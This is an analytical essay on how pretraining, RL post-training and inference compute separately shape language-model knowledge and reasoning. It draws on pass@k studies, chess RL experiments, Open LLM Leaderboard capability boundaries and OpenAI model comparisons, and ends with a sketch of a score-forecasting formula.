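The same experiments give a different result for general text. The table shows models trained on the same mathematical text, with their mathematics scores when they give one answer per problem. The last column converts the gain to ability, as in earlier sections.

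| Parameters | General text (tokens) | Before RL | After RL | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 0.47 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 0.43 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 0.38 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 0.31 |

RL added about the same amount of ability to each model, and least to the strongest. With five models we can't say much about the exact pattern, but there is no sign that additional general pretraining makes RL more effective. RL seems to build specifically on relevant pretraining, which would also explain why pretraining seemed to have a strong effect on RL in chess, where all of it was relevant.

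The models in the third and fourth rows of the table used the same pretraining compute, but the smaller one, which was trained on more text, scored 4.4 points higher after RL. Training the larger model on twice as much text nearly doubled its score before RL. That jump is surprisingly large and comes from a single pair of models, so I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from it.

The gains from RL also levelled off. Qi and colleagues put this at about 8 to 16 passes over 100,000 problems in their discussion, but at 4 to 8 in their summary. Pass@16 peaked earlier and dropped markedly after 4 passes, even as the share of correct answers kept rising on problems the model could solve at all. The model was becoming more reliable on some problems while it stopped solving others.

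### Does RL only sharpen what the base model could do?

That pattern is central to a dispute about what RL does. Some researchers argue that RL only sharpens a model, so that it more often produces correct answers it could already find, while others argue that RL can teach the model something new.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its pass@*k* on that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 1% success rate, its pass@256 is 92%. On a test of two problems, a model might solve the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time before RL, then the first 80% of the time and the second never after RL. Its pass@1 would rise from 16% to 40%, but its pass@256 would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

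In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after RL on six mathematics benchmarks. The RL-trained models did better when allowed one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The original models could also solve nearly every AIME problem that their RL-trained versions solved.

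Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. A program that guessed at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. They found at least one sound solution for 5 of 6 such problems on AIME and for 24 of 25 grade-school problems. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a program rarely passes all its tests by luck. Guessing alone can't explain the result, although the AIME check covers only six problems.

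If this account is right, RL has much the same effect on mathematics as Yang and colleagues found it has on facts. The range of problems a model can solve would follow pretraining, and only its success rate on a single attempt would follow RL. The weak form of the hypothesis could still hold for ordinary benchmark scores, which mostly count single attempts, but it would fail for pass@256. Sharpening could also continue for a long time, since each of the six RL algorithms Yue and colleagues tried left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

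A model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts, so their comparison doesn't show that all post-training has this limit. They also leave open what much longer RL runs would do.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue instead that a model can learn a new skill in RL by combining old ones. As a hypothetical example, a model might be able to reverse a word and to delete its vowels, but fail to do one after the other. On their account, RL can teach it to chain such operations in general. They report that this ability carried over to a second task whose skills the model had never practised combining in RL, provided it had already learned that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data had no such effect. According to a summary posted with the paper, RL's pass@*k* advantage may shrink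 on easy problems, as in Yue's experiments, but widens on hard ones.

If Yuan and colleagues are right, RL compute improves reasoning in a way that giving the base model more attempts can't easily match. That would favour the weak form but not the strong form, because the model still needs the basic skills before RL begins.

Other experiments suggest that the result depends on what the RL problems reward. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, without any problems that needed two of them together. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but mostly failed to combine them, and their scores stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined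 tasks helped with the separate skills.

When RL does reward combinations, the gains can be large. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 74% after this training, compared with 46% after RL on the original problems. These scores are averages over single attempts, so they don't show how well the base model could have done with hundreds of attempts.

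*Select and Improve* (2026) notes that its result is in tension with Yuan's. RL on chains of three to five problems worked only if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL achieved nothing, even though the model could solve each part separately. A likely reason is that RL has nothing to reinforce if the model never completes a chain. How well RL teaches combinations would then depend on whether earlier training had enabled the model to succeed at them at least occasionally.

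Pass@*k* may also be too coarse to settle the question, since it measures only whether a model solved a problem, not how. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They looked at the structure of each solution and found that RL-trained models could handle more numbers than in training and use forms of expression that were absent from training. The models learned balanced expressions before deeply nested ones, and some nested forms remained difficult.

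### Easy and hard puzzles

In chess, researchers can calculate the probability that a model gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues compared these probabilities before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, which helps explain why pass@16 barely rose.

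In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. RL then made the right move the most likely, though another wrong move kept a substantial share.

If RL only sharpened the model's probabilities, it would raise them all to the same power and rescale the results to add up to one. For a model with 50 million parameters, the best single power accounted for only about 17% of the change in move probabilities, so RL changed the model differently from puzzle to puzzle.

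The two sides may still be describing some of the same events, but with different thresholds for what RL "discovers". A move that has a probability of 4% before RL counts as a discovery in the chess study if RL lifts it into the top three. But the model would almost certainly have played that move at least once in 128 attempts before RL, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues it could already play it.

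The difference matters in practice when a problem takes several moves in a row. Suppose a puzzle takes three correct moves and the model gives each a probability of 4%, independently of the others. It solves the puzzle about once in 16,000 attempts, and its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1.6%. If RL raises each move to 60%, the model solves the puzzle 22% of the time on a single attempt. RL has only sharpened the individual moves, but the complete solution is new in practice. By the same arithmetic, RL's advantage should shrink with more attempts on short, easy problems and persist on long, hard ones, as Yuan and colleagues report. Pretraining still has a large role, because if each move had started at 0.1%, the model would have solved the puzzle about once in a billion attempts, and RL would have had almost no successes to reward.

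## What separates models that had the same pretraining compute?

Models trained from scratch in a laboratory allow clean comparisons, but they are much smaller than the models people use. A rougher comparison is possible for larger models when a developer publishes a base model and hundreds of other people post-train it differently. These versions share the same pretraining, so any difference between their scores must come from what happened after pretraining or from how they were tested.

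*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 7,000 models of this kind. Most came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. The leaderboard's second version held 4,576 models when it closed in March 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 more models themselves, released up to March 2026. In their leaderboard data, 633 models descend from a single base model, Llama 3 8B.

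### The best that a base model can become

Zhang and colleagues estimate the score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute after good post-training. They use the capability boundary, which is the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed at that compute. They avoid using the single best score because it may come from luck or from tuning a model to the benchmark. For example, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose name suggests such tuning, scored 48% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 8%.

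The fit penalises models more for being above the boundary than below it. A model 10 points above adds 9.8 to the total penalty, and one 10 points below adds 0.2. Because of this 49-to-1 ratio, the total is smallest when about 2% of models lie above the boundary. The boundary is again a logistic curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling, plotted against the logarithm of pretraining compute.

They then tested whether the boundary holds for newer models. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others lasting three months each. They fitted the boundary on each period and checked it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered. The coverage error is the share of newer models at or below the old boundary, minus the intended 98%. If the share is 95%, the error is −3 points, and 5% of newer models beat the boundary instead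 of the intended 2%.

The table shows the results for the six benchmarks. The attainable scores are for models pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the compute used to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Form of answer | Attainable score | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge, with some reasoning | Multiple choice | 56% | Stable |
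| GPQA | Expert science | Multiple choice | 42% | Stable |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks, many of them logical | Multiple choice | 70% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories, such as murder mysteries | Multiple choice | 54% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | Written | 54% | Rises |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | Written | 83% | Rises at first |

"Stable" means that the coverage error stayed within 2 points of zero, which is a lenient standard. A boundary that is much too high would pass, because the error can't exceed +2 points even for a line above every model. An error of −2 points means that 4% of newer models scored above the line, twice the intended share. The penalty measured on the newer models also stayed steady, but it too increases little when the line is too high. The test therefore shows little more than that, on four of the benchmarks, newer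 models did not exceed the old boundary in large numbers from one period to the next.

Accounting for compute improved the predictions less than one might expect. The curve had an average coverage error of 2.2 points on the newer models, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, and the curve's penalty was about a fifth lower.

### Where post-training made the difference

Official base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but they score far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval across the whole range of pretraining compute. Post-training can therefore add little on MMLU-Pro, the most knowledge-heavy of the six benchmarks, but a lot on the competition mathematics in MATH Level 5, as the weak form of the separate-inputs hypothesis predicts.

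For example, three models from the leaderboard each took between 7 and 8 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain, by the formula from the first section. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) lists their scores, sizes and amounts of training text.

| | DeepSeek LLM 67B Chat | Yi-1.5 34B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | January 2024 | May 2024 | July 2024 |
| Pretraining tokens | 2 trillion | 3.6 trillion | 15 trillion |
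| MMLU-Pro | 39% | 45% | 38% |
| GPQA | 32% | 36% | 27% |
| BBH | 52% | 61% | 51% |
| MuSR | 51% | 43% | 39% |
| MATH Level 5 | 7% | 25% | 19% |
| IFEval | 56% | 61% | 79% |

The MMLU-Pro scores lie within 7 points of each other, although the largest model has eight times as many parameters as the smallest. The largest model's extra capacity for facts evidently didn't help much on this test, perhaps because it was trained on much less text. The highest MATH score is more than three times the lowest. I chose these models because their compute matched, and three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the same pattern appears in the larger dataset.

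Zhang and colleagues also fitted the boundary as a function of model size and release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. They conclude that scale still limits knowledge, and that post-training doesn't remove the advantage of larger base models.

The rise on MMLU-Pro is compatible with the stable boundary in the first table, because that boundary is for a fixed amount of compute and this one is for a fixed number of parameters. Pretraining a model with 13 billion parameters takes 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP on 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ on 15 trillion, so a developer can increase the model's compute more than sevenfold without changing its size.

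The late effect of size is larger for mathematics than for MMLU-Pro, which weakens the case for tying scale to knowledge. The fitted effects are 0.76 and 0.47 on the logit scale, the ability scale used in earlier sections. If these are effects per unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count, as seems likely, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.75 units on MATH Level 5 and 1.08 on MMLU-Pro. Starting from a 13-billion-parameter model, that raises the MATH Level 5 score from 94% to 99% and the MMLU-Pro score from 52% to 76%. Larger models keep a visible advantage on MMLU-Pro largely because smaller models' scores still have room to rise.

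Gains on different benchmarks may not be directly comparable, because some tests have steeper curves, so we compare the effect of time with the effect of size within each benchmark. On MATH Level 5, the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose as much between the earliest and latest dates as it would from 3.6 tenfold increases in size. On MMLU-Pro, the rise was equivalent to only 1.7 tenfold increases, or about 2.3 after a correction for guessing. Relative to the effect of size, mathematics has gained more from whatever changed over time, though size has helped on both benchmarks.

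The starting values behind this calculation are doubtful because the fit gives size no effect on MMLU-Pro at the earliest date, even though the published scores that Li collected closely follow size.

With the newly tested models, the boundary on MATH Level 5 advanced mainly at high pretraining compute, with little sign of improvement at low compute. If post-training added mathematical ability independently of pretraining, small models should have improved too. The multiplying view predicts this uneven improvement, and it agrees with the chess experiments, in which more pretraining raised the whole RL curve. But developers that can afford large pretraining runs can usually afford more RL too, and gains by weak models are hard to see on the flat lower end of the logistic curve.

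Results on MuSR also hint that the stages interact. Larger base models did no better than smaller ones, but among post-trained models the boundary rose clearly with size. Larger models may have potential that only post-training brings out. However, Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that few models beat random guessing on MuSR, so the base models may have scored too close to chance for any difference to show.

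### Reasoning tests that leave no room to reason

BBH and MuSR mostly test reasoning, but their boundaries stayed as stable as those of MMLU-Pro and GPQA. This looks like a serious problem for the hypothesis, since reasoning should have improved as post-training improved.

The leaderboard's scoring method offers a simpler explanation. EleutherAI's *Leaderboard evaluations*, the documentation for the software behind the leaderboard, lists BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR as multiple-choice tests and MATH and IFEval as generative ones, where the model writes its answer. On a multiple-choice test, the software only compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so an RL-trained model that would normally reason for thousands of tokens has to answer at once. Scores moved only on the two generative tests, and IFEval isn't a reasoning test.

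Models score higher on these tests when the scoring lets them write out their reasoning. The abstract of the BBH paper, which EleutherAI reproduces, reports that OpenAI's Codex model beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks when it reasoned step by step. It also says that testing without written reasoning substantially underestimates what models can do. The MMLU-Pro abstract also reports higher scores with reasoning than with direct answers.

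In the published scores that Li collected, GPQA Diamond also rose quickly among models of the same size. Li held parameters fixed instead of compute, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but post-training almost certainly affects GPQA scores. This makes the stable boundaries on BBH and MuSR weak evidence against the hypothesis, and the stable boundary on MMLU-Pro equally weak evidence for it. Fact-recall tests with free-form answers, such as SimpleQA, don't have this problem, and on Li's questions recall hardly improved at a fixed model size.

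MATH Level 5 has its own scoring problem. Hugging Face notes that answers must fit a very specific output format. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 1% on the benchmark, while its predecessor, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, scored 38%. The newer model scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, slightly more than the older one, so its low MATH score was probably due to answers in a form the checker didn't accept rather than a loss of math ability.

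Hugging Face also saw chat versions of some models score well below their base models on MATH, apparently because chat training had made them too wordy. Such failures should have little effect on the boundary, because it depends only on the best descendants of each base model. But teaching models the expected format could account for part of the boundary's rise and part of the gap between it and the base models.

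### One rising component

Zhang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the six benchmarks. Three components accounted for about 95% of the variance. The boundary of the first rose clearly with pretraining compute, while those of the second and third stayed almost flat. They infer that compute improves models mainly along one axis, which supports the idea of a general factor.

The separate-inputs hypothesis could produce the same result, though. If pretraining alone drives knowledge, post-training alone drives mathematics, and the two kinds of training vary independently, one component would rise with pretraining compute and another would not. A component that follows RL should look flat on a chart of pretraining compute, and so should a component that consists of random quirks. Distinguishing them would require a measure of RL compute.

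A flat line could also mean that a component declines with more pretraining, because the fitted curve can rise or stay level but can't fall. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a component that contrasts mathematics with knowledge might have mathematics at its positive end. If more pretraining shifted models towards knowledge, their scores on that component would fall, and the best available fit would be a flat line.

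Among closed models from the leading companies, benchmarks differ more clearly in how scores relate to pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to public scores for models with known compute. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME did not. The sample is much smaller, and the best models are close to the maximum score on MATH, which would flatten any curve. The mock AIME is harder, so a ceiling is a less convincing explanation for its results. A reasoning model can do very well on it with modest pretraining, which I think is the study's best evidence for the weak form.

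### What a release date stands in for

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that nobody recorded how much compute the post-training used. Zhang and colleagues know each model's release date and the pretraining compute of its base model. The rise in the mathematics boundary over time could come from RL, which grew over the same period, or from the many other differences between newer and older models.

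Later models often have better pretraining data. They may also have learned from worked solutions by a stronger model, which Cheng and colleagues showed can raise mathematics scores without RL. Later models also make better use of long answers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that they score higher on most benchmarks at the largest token budget tested, with the medical test HealthBench as the main exception. On every benchmark, they also tended to need fewer tokens before they solved anything. The rank correlations imply that the newer model of a pair began succeeding with fewer tokens in roughly 67% to 73% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Newer models gained more from each additional token on some tasks but not on others.

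A newer model may also score higher because it was trained on many problems like those in the test, even if none of the test questions leaked into its training data. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and others on this effect, which they call training on the test task.

The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard seems to contain an example. Zhang and colleagues divided it into periods, and the boundaries for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, among other benchmarks, jumped between the first two. Hugging Face says both had ended up in some fine-tuning datasets. By the third period every benchmark had levelled off, and more pretraining compute still brought a clear advantage only on MMLU. This pattern could mean that knowledge follows pretraining while reasoning follows post-training, but it would look much the same if people had trained models on GSM8K until size stopped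 mattering.

For newer models, Zhang and colleagues checked whether leaked questions had inflated AIME 2025 scores by comparing them with scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems that came out before any of the models in the comparison. Only models released after the 2025 contest could have been trained on its questions, so if leaks had inflated scores, those models should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Among 90 results, the later models did slightly better than predicted, but the difference was within the range of chance (p = 0.15). This makes a large leak less likely. The comparison can't detect general practice at competition problems, because that would raise both scores.

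Later post-training isn't always an improvement either. Llama 3 70B answered about 40% of GPQA questions correctly as a base model, but about 29% after Meta's instruction tuning, with identical pretraining. On the leaderboard's scale, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, its score fell from 19.67 to 4.92. Hugging Face wondered whether the tuning had damaged expert knowledge. The model may instead have lost some ability to answer without writing anything first. The boundary can't be used to tell which happened, because it leaves out weaker versions.

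Comparing descendants of Llama 3 8B could remove several of these uncertainties. The leaderboard data contain 167 of these models from the first period and 197 from the last, and better pretraining can't explain any improvement between the two groups. But their developers would still have to report how much RL they used and where their training examples came from.

### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

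OpenAI's releases provide a natural experiment because pretraining and RL varied separately. GPT-4.5 had much more pretraining than GPT-4o, while o1 and o3-mini had more RL and wrote long chains of reasoning. OpenAI doesn't publish the amounts, but Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes an OpenAI system architect who says the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" in compute, and notes that OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o.

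The table gives the scores that OpenAI published with GPT-4.5. It did not include o1 in the comparison beyond SimpleQA.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.2% | 62.5% | 47% | 15% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | – | 87.3% |
| GPQA | 53.6% | 71.4% | – | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | – | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | 23.3% | 32.6% | – | 10.8% |

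GPT-4.5 is 47.5 points ahead of o3-mini on fact recall and 50.6 points behind it on competition mathematics. A single capability score can't reproduce this reversal, because the model with the higher score should do better on both tests.

But the reversal doesn't show how RL affected recall. Futurism describes o3-mini as a cheaper and smaller version of OpenAI's reasoning model, so its low SimpleQA score may just be due to having less capacity to store facts. Starting from GPT-4o and changing one input at a time is more useful.

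With more pretraining, the SimpleQA score rises by 24 points and the AIME score by 27. On the ability scale, with a slope of 1, those gains are about 1.0 and 1.7 units. AIME has only 30 problems, so the second figure is rough, but pretraining seems to have helped mathematics at least as much as recall. This is further evidence against the strong form. It is consistent with the weak form, because a large pretraining run can greatly improve a model's mathematics and still leave it far behind a model with more RL.

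The other change, which led to o1, was RL and longer thinking. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, these added only about 9 points on SimpleQA. On AIME, o1 scored anywhere from 20% to 80% depending on how long it thought, according to Ord's readings of OpenAI's charts. The SimpleQA gain would have been a little larger if o1 had attempted every question. Data Phoenix, a newsletter, reports that o1 answered 44% of the questions wrong, so it declined about 9%, while GPT-4o answered practically all of them.

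GPT-4.5 also outscored o1 on a second recall test, PersonQA, which asks for public facts about people. GPT-4.5 scored 78% and o1 scored 55%, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*.

Neither model led on both programming benchmarks. The smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, was 23 points ahead of GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 22 points behind it on SWE-Lancer Diamond. Automatic tests can check much of the work in both, so a forecaster who classed all code as "verifiable reasoning" would have been wrong about one of them. Some programming jobs may require more remembered detail than others, or o3-mini may have had more practice with one format.

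The comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining compute. OpenAI says it also scaled up post-training for GPT-4.5, improved the architecture, and used new methods for training large models on data from smaller ones. If some of that data contained worked mathematics, part of the AIME gain came from post-training rather than the larger pretraining run. A gain of this size from pretraining is at least plausible. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow drew a trend through eight Llama 3 models of different sizes and found GPT-4.5 on or above it.

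### Why GPT-5 took less compute

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT had used more than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the difference in scale between pretraining and post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute improved models at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

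Epoch AI's illustrative budget has $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million. The developer could also keep post-training at $2 million, apply the new post-training methods, and match the old performance with $20 million of pretraining. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark, so a saving measured on mathematics or code may not hold for obscure facts.

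OpenAI could have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because experiments on a large one take more time and compute, and because it lacked enough good training problems. Competition also left OpenAI little time. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and considered that a disaster.

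According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. A model can reason or look things up on those tasks, so they test only half of the hypothesis. The other half predicts that GPT-5 improved little or not at all at recalling obscure facts without a search engine, and that it got worse if it also has fewer parameters.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute. Some much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat them on benchmarks. Most of the progress between the leading models must therefore have come from post-training, better data, better methods and longer answers. This fits the lack of a relation between FLOP and mathematics scores among closed models.

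Such comparisons were possible only because post-training used little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, after which tripling it would be a major expense. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. If developers increase pretraining and RL together again, it will be harder to separate the effects of each by comparing their flagship models.

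Training compute is also becoming harder to count. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. The formulas in the first section exclude it, so two models could have the same recorded pretraining compute even though one learned from the output of a model that took much more compute to train.

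## How would one forecast scores from training inputs?

To forecast a benchmark score, one has to estimate a model's ability and how that ability translates into a score. One can estimate ability from the model's earlier test results, its training inputs, or both. Forecasts from test results are simpler because they need no information about training.

### One score per model

The simplest forecasts use a single capability number, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. To forecast scores on a new benchmark, a forecaster needs results from a few models that already have an index score. The forecaster uses these results to estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope, then applies the logistic formula to predict how every other model on the index would score on that benchmark. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster also has to extrapolate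 its index score, for example from the past trend.

This method loses each model's relative strengths. A September 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Fable 5.1 leads Astra 167 to 164 on Epoch AI's software index, although one would expect from the general scores that Astra would be slightly ahead on everything. Astra's 170 on the mathematics index is a record.

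### A few capabilities instead of one

Measuring how an ability grows with compute normally requires training a series of models, which few researchers can afford. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 existing base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

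Their observational scaling laws describe each model with a short list of capabilities, *S*, and connect it to scores and compute with three equations:

- score on a standard benchmark ≈ γ · *S*
- *S* ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν
- logit(score on a new task) ≈ β · *S* + α

The dot denotes a weighted sum of the capabilities. The logit is the ability scale from earlier sections. The weights γ differ between benchmarks, and β and α differ between tasks. Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns pretraining compute into capabilities.

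Ruan and colleagues found the capabilities by running a principal component analysis on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. They interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning (with high weights on mathematics and code) and the third as programming. Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9.

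The equations also let one compare models from different families. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 2 units of ability on some task within the Llama 2 family, and a model from another family is 1 unit above Llama 2 7B. That model performs like a Llama 2 model trained with about 3.2 (10^0.5) times the compute of Llama 2 7B, regardless of how much compute its own developer used.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by generally fitting it to the 47 models with no more pretraining compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicting the scores of the 30 models with more. They chose four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning that small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. The tasks were subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit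 to a quarter of that level, because too many models below the original limit already had near-perfect scores. The curves fitted to the weaker models predicted the rise in the stronger models' scores well.

They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions still held for the emergent tasks. In another test, they set aside the top tenth of models on two agentic benchmarks and closely predicted GPT-4's results from weaker models.

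These tests mostly support the equation that connects capabilities to new tasks. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's agentic scores from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, without knowing its compute. In July 2024 they revised the paper to emphasise that their predictions start from benchmarks rather than FLOP. A forecaster who knows only the training inputs must also rely on the compute equation and know which family's line applies. That equation uses pretraining compute, and the main analysis used base models, so neither can show what RL contributes to reasoning.

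### Fewer coefficients per family

Open model families usually come in only three to five sizes. With three capabilities, the compute equation needs three slopes and three starting levels for each family, which is a lot to estimate from so few models. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) criticize the method more harshly in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, saying that it assigns a separate coefficient to every pair of family and benchmark and therefore fits poorly and predicts weakly. This describes the older compute laws better than Ruan's equations, in which all benchmarks share a family's slopes, but Ruan's equations still have few models per family to fit.

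Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced the number of coefficients by giving all families the same slopes. Their formula for each skill is

skill = family efficiency + b₁ × log(parameters) + b₂ × log(tokens) + b₃ × log(parameters) × log(tokens)

Only the efficiency differs between families, so one tested model is enough to place a family on the curve. The last term lets the value of extra text depend on model size. The formula also treats parameters and tokens separately, while Ruan's equations combine them into FLOP.

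This is the closest published work to an input-indexed model, but its results only partly match the separate-inputs hypothesis. Across 12 benchmarks and up to 30 model families, reasoning depended mainly on model size and only slightly on tokens, while knowledge depended strongly on both. The skill names can be misleading, because the knowledge skill comes from school science questions and two tests of common sense, while MMLU and MMLU-Pro load on reasoning. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on knowledge, and it raised reasoning in some families and lowered it in others.

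Maia Polo and colleagues also extended their forecasts to inference compute. They used a model's predicted skills to estimate its chance of solving each MATH problem in one attempt, then calculated pass@*k* from these estimates. The method accurately predicted the pass@*k* curves of three held-out models. It covers repeated attempts but not longer chains of reasoning, which have been the more important use of inference compute since o1.

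Cai and colleagues kept the shared slopes but treated each family's efficiency as a random draw from a common distribution. This let them put an interval around a forecast for an untested model, which is useful because families differ so much. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, they found that separate patterns for each skill described scaling better than one overall law.

The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that Ruan's main component is largely a stand-in for model size, and that principal components capture measurement error along with ability. It proposes modelling capabilities as a function of size, and scores as a function of capabilities with some error. None of these laws has a term for RL compute. Zhang and colleagues' capability boundary includes post-training, but only as the best result developers have achieved so far.

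### A term for each ability

The following model, which predicts scores from training inputs, illustrates one form that a forecast based on the hypothesis could take. It hasn't been fitted to data, and other forms would be just as reasonable.

- knowledge = k₀ + k₁*P* + k₂*T*
- reasoning = r₀ + r₁*F* + r₂*R* + r₃*I* + r₄ × *F* × *R*
- score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*u* × knowledge + *v* × reasoning − *D*)))

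*P* is total parameters, *T* is pretraining tokens, and *F*, *R* and *I* are pretraining, RL and inference compute. All five are base-10 logarithms relative to a reference model, so 0 means the same amount as the reference and 1 means ten times as much. The weights *u* and *v* describe the benchmark and add up to 1. *u* would be close to 1 for SimpleQA, close to 0 for AIME, and in between for GPQA. As before, *a* is the benchmark's slope and *D* is its difficulty.

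The views from the first section correspond to different coefficients. Under the strong form of the hypothesis, r₁ and r₄ are zero, so pretraining compute has no effect on reasoning. Under the multiplying view, r₄ is positive. If r₂ = 1 and r₄ = 0.3, for example, ten times as much RL compute adds 1 unit of reasoning to the reference model, but 1.3 units to a model with ten times its pretraining compute.

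The evidence for a positive r₄ is mixed. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, relevant pretraining text made RL more effective, but general text did not. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss of a commercial coding model improved its results after RL. This supports a positive r₁, but it would support a positive r₄ only if the gain from RL also grew.

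A usable version would need several repairs:

- The logarithm of zero is undefined, so models without any RL need separate treatment.
- The score rises in a straight line on the ability scale forever, whereas real RL runs level off.
- The knowledge term covers stored facts and leaves out refusals and retrieval, which post-training can change.
- Because *u* and *v* combine the abilities by addition, strong reasoning can make up for a missing fact. For many GPQA questions it would be better to multiply the chance of knowing the facts by the chance of reasoning correctly.

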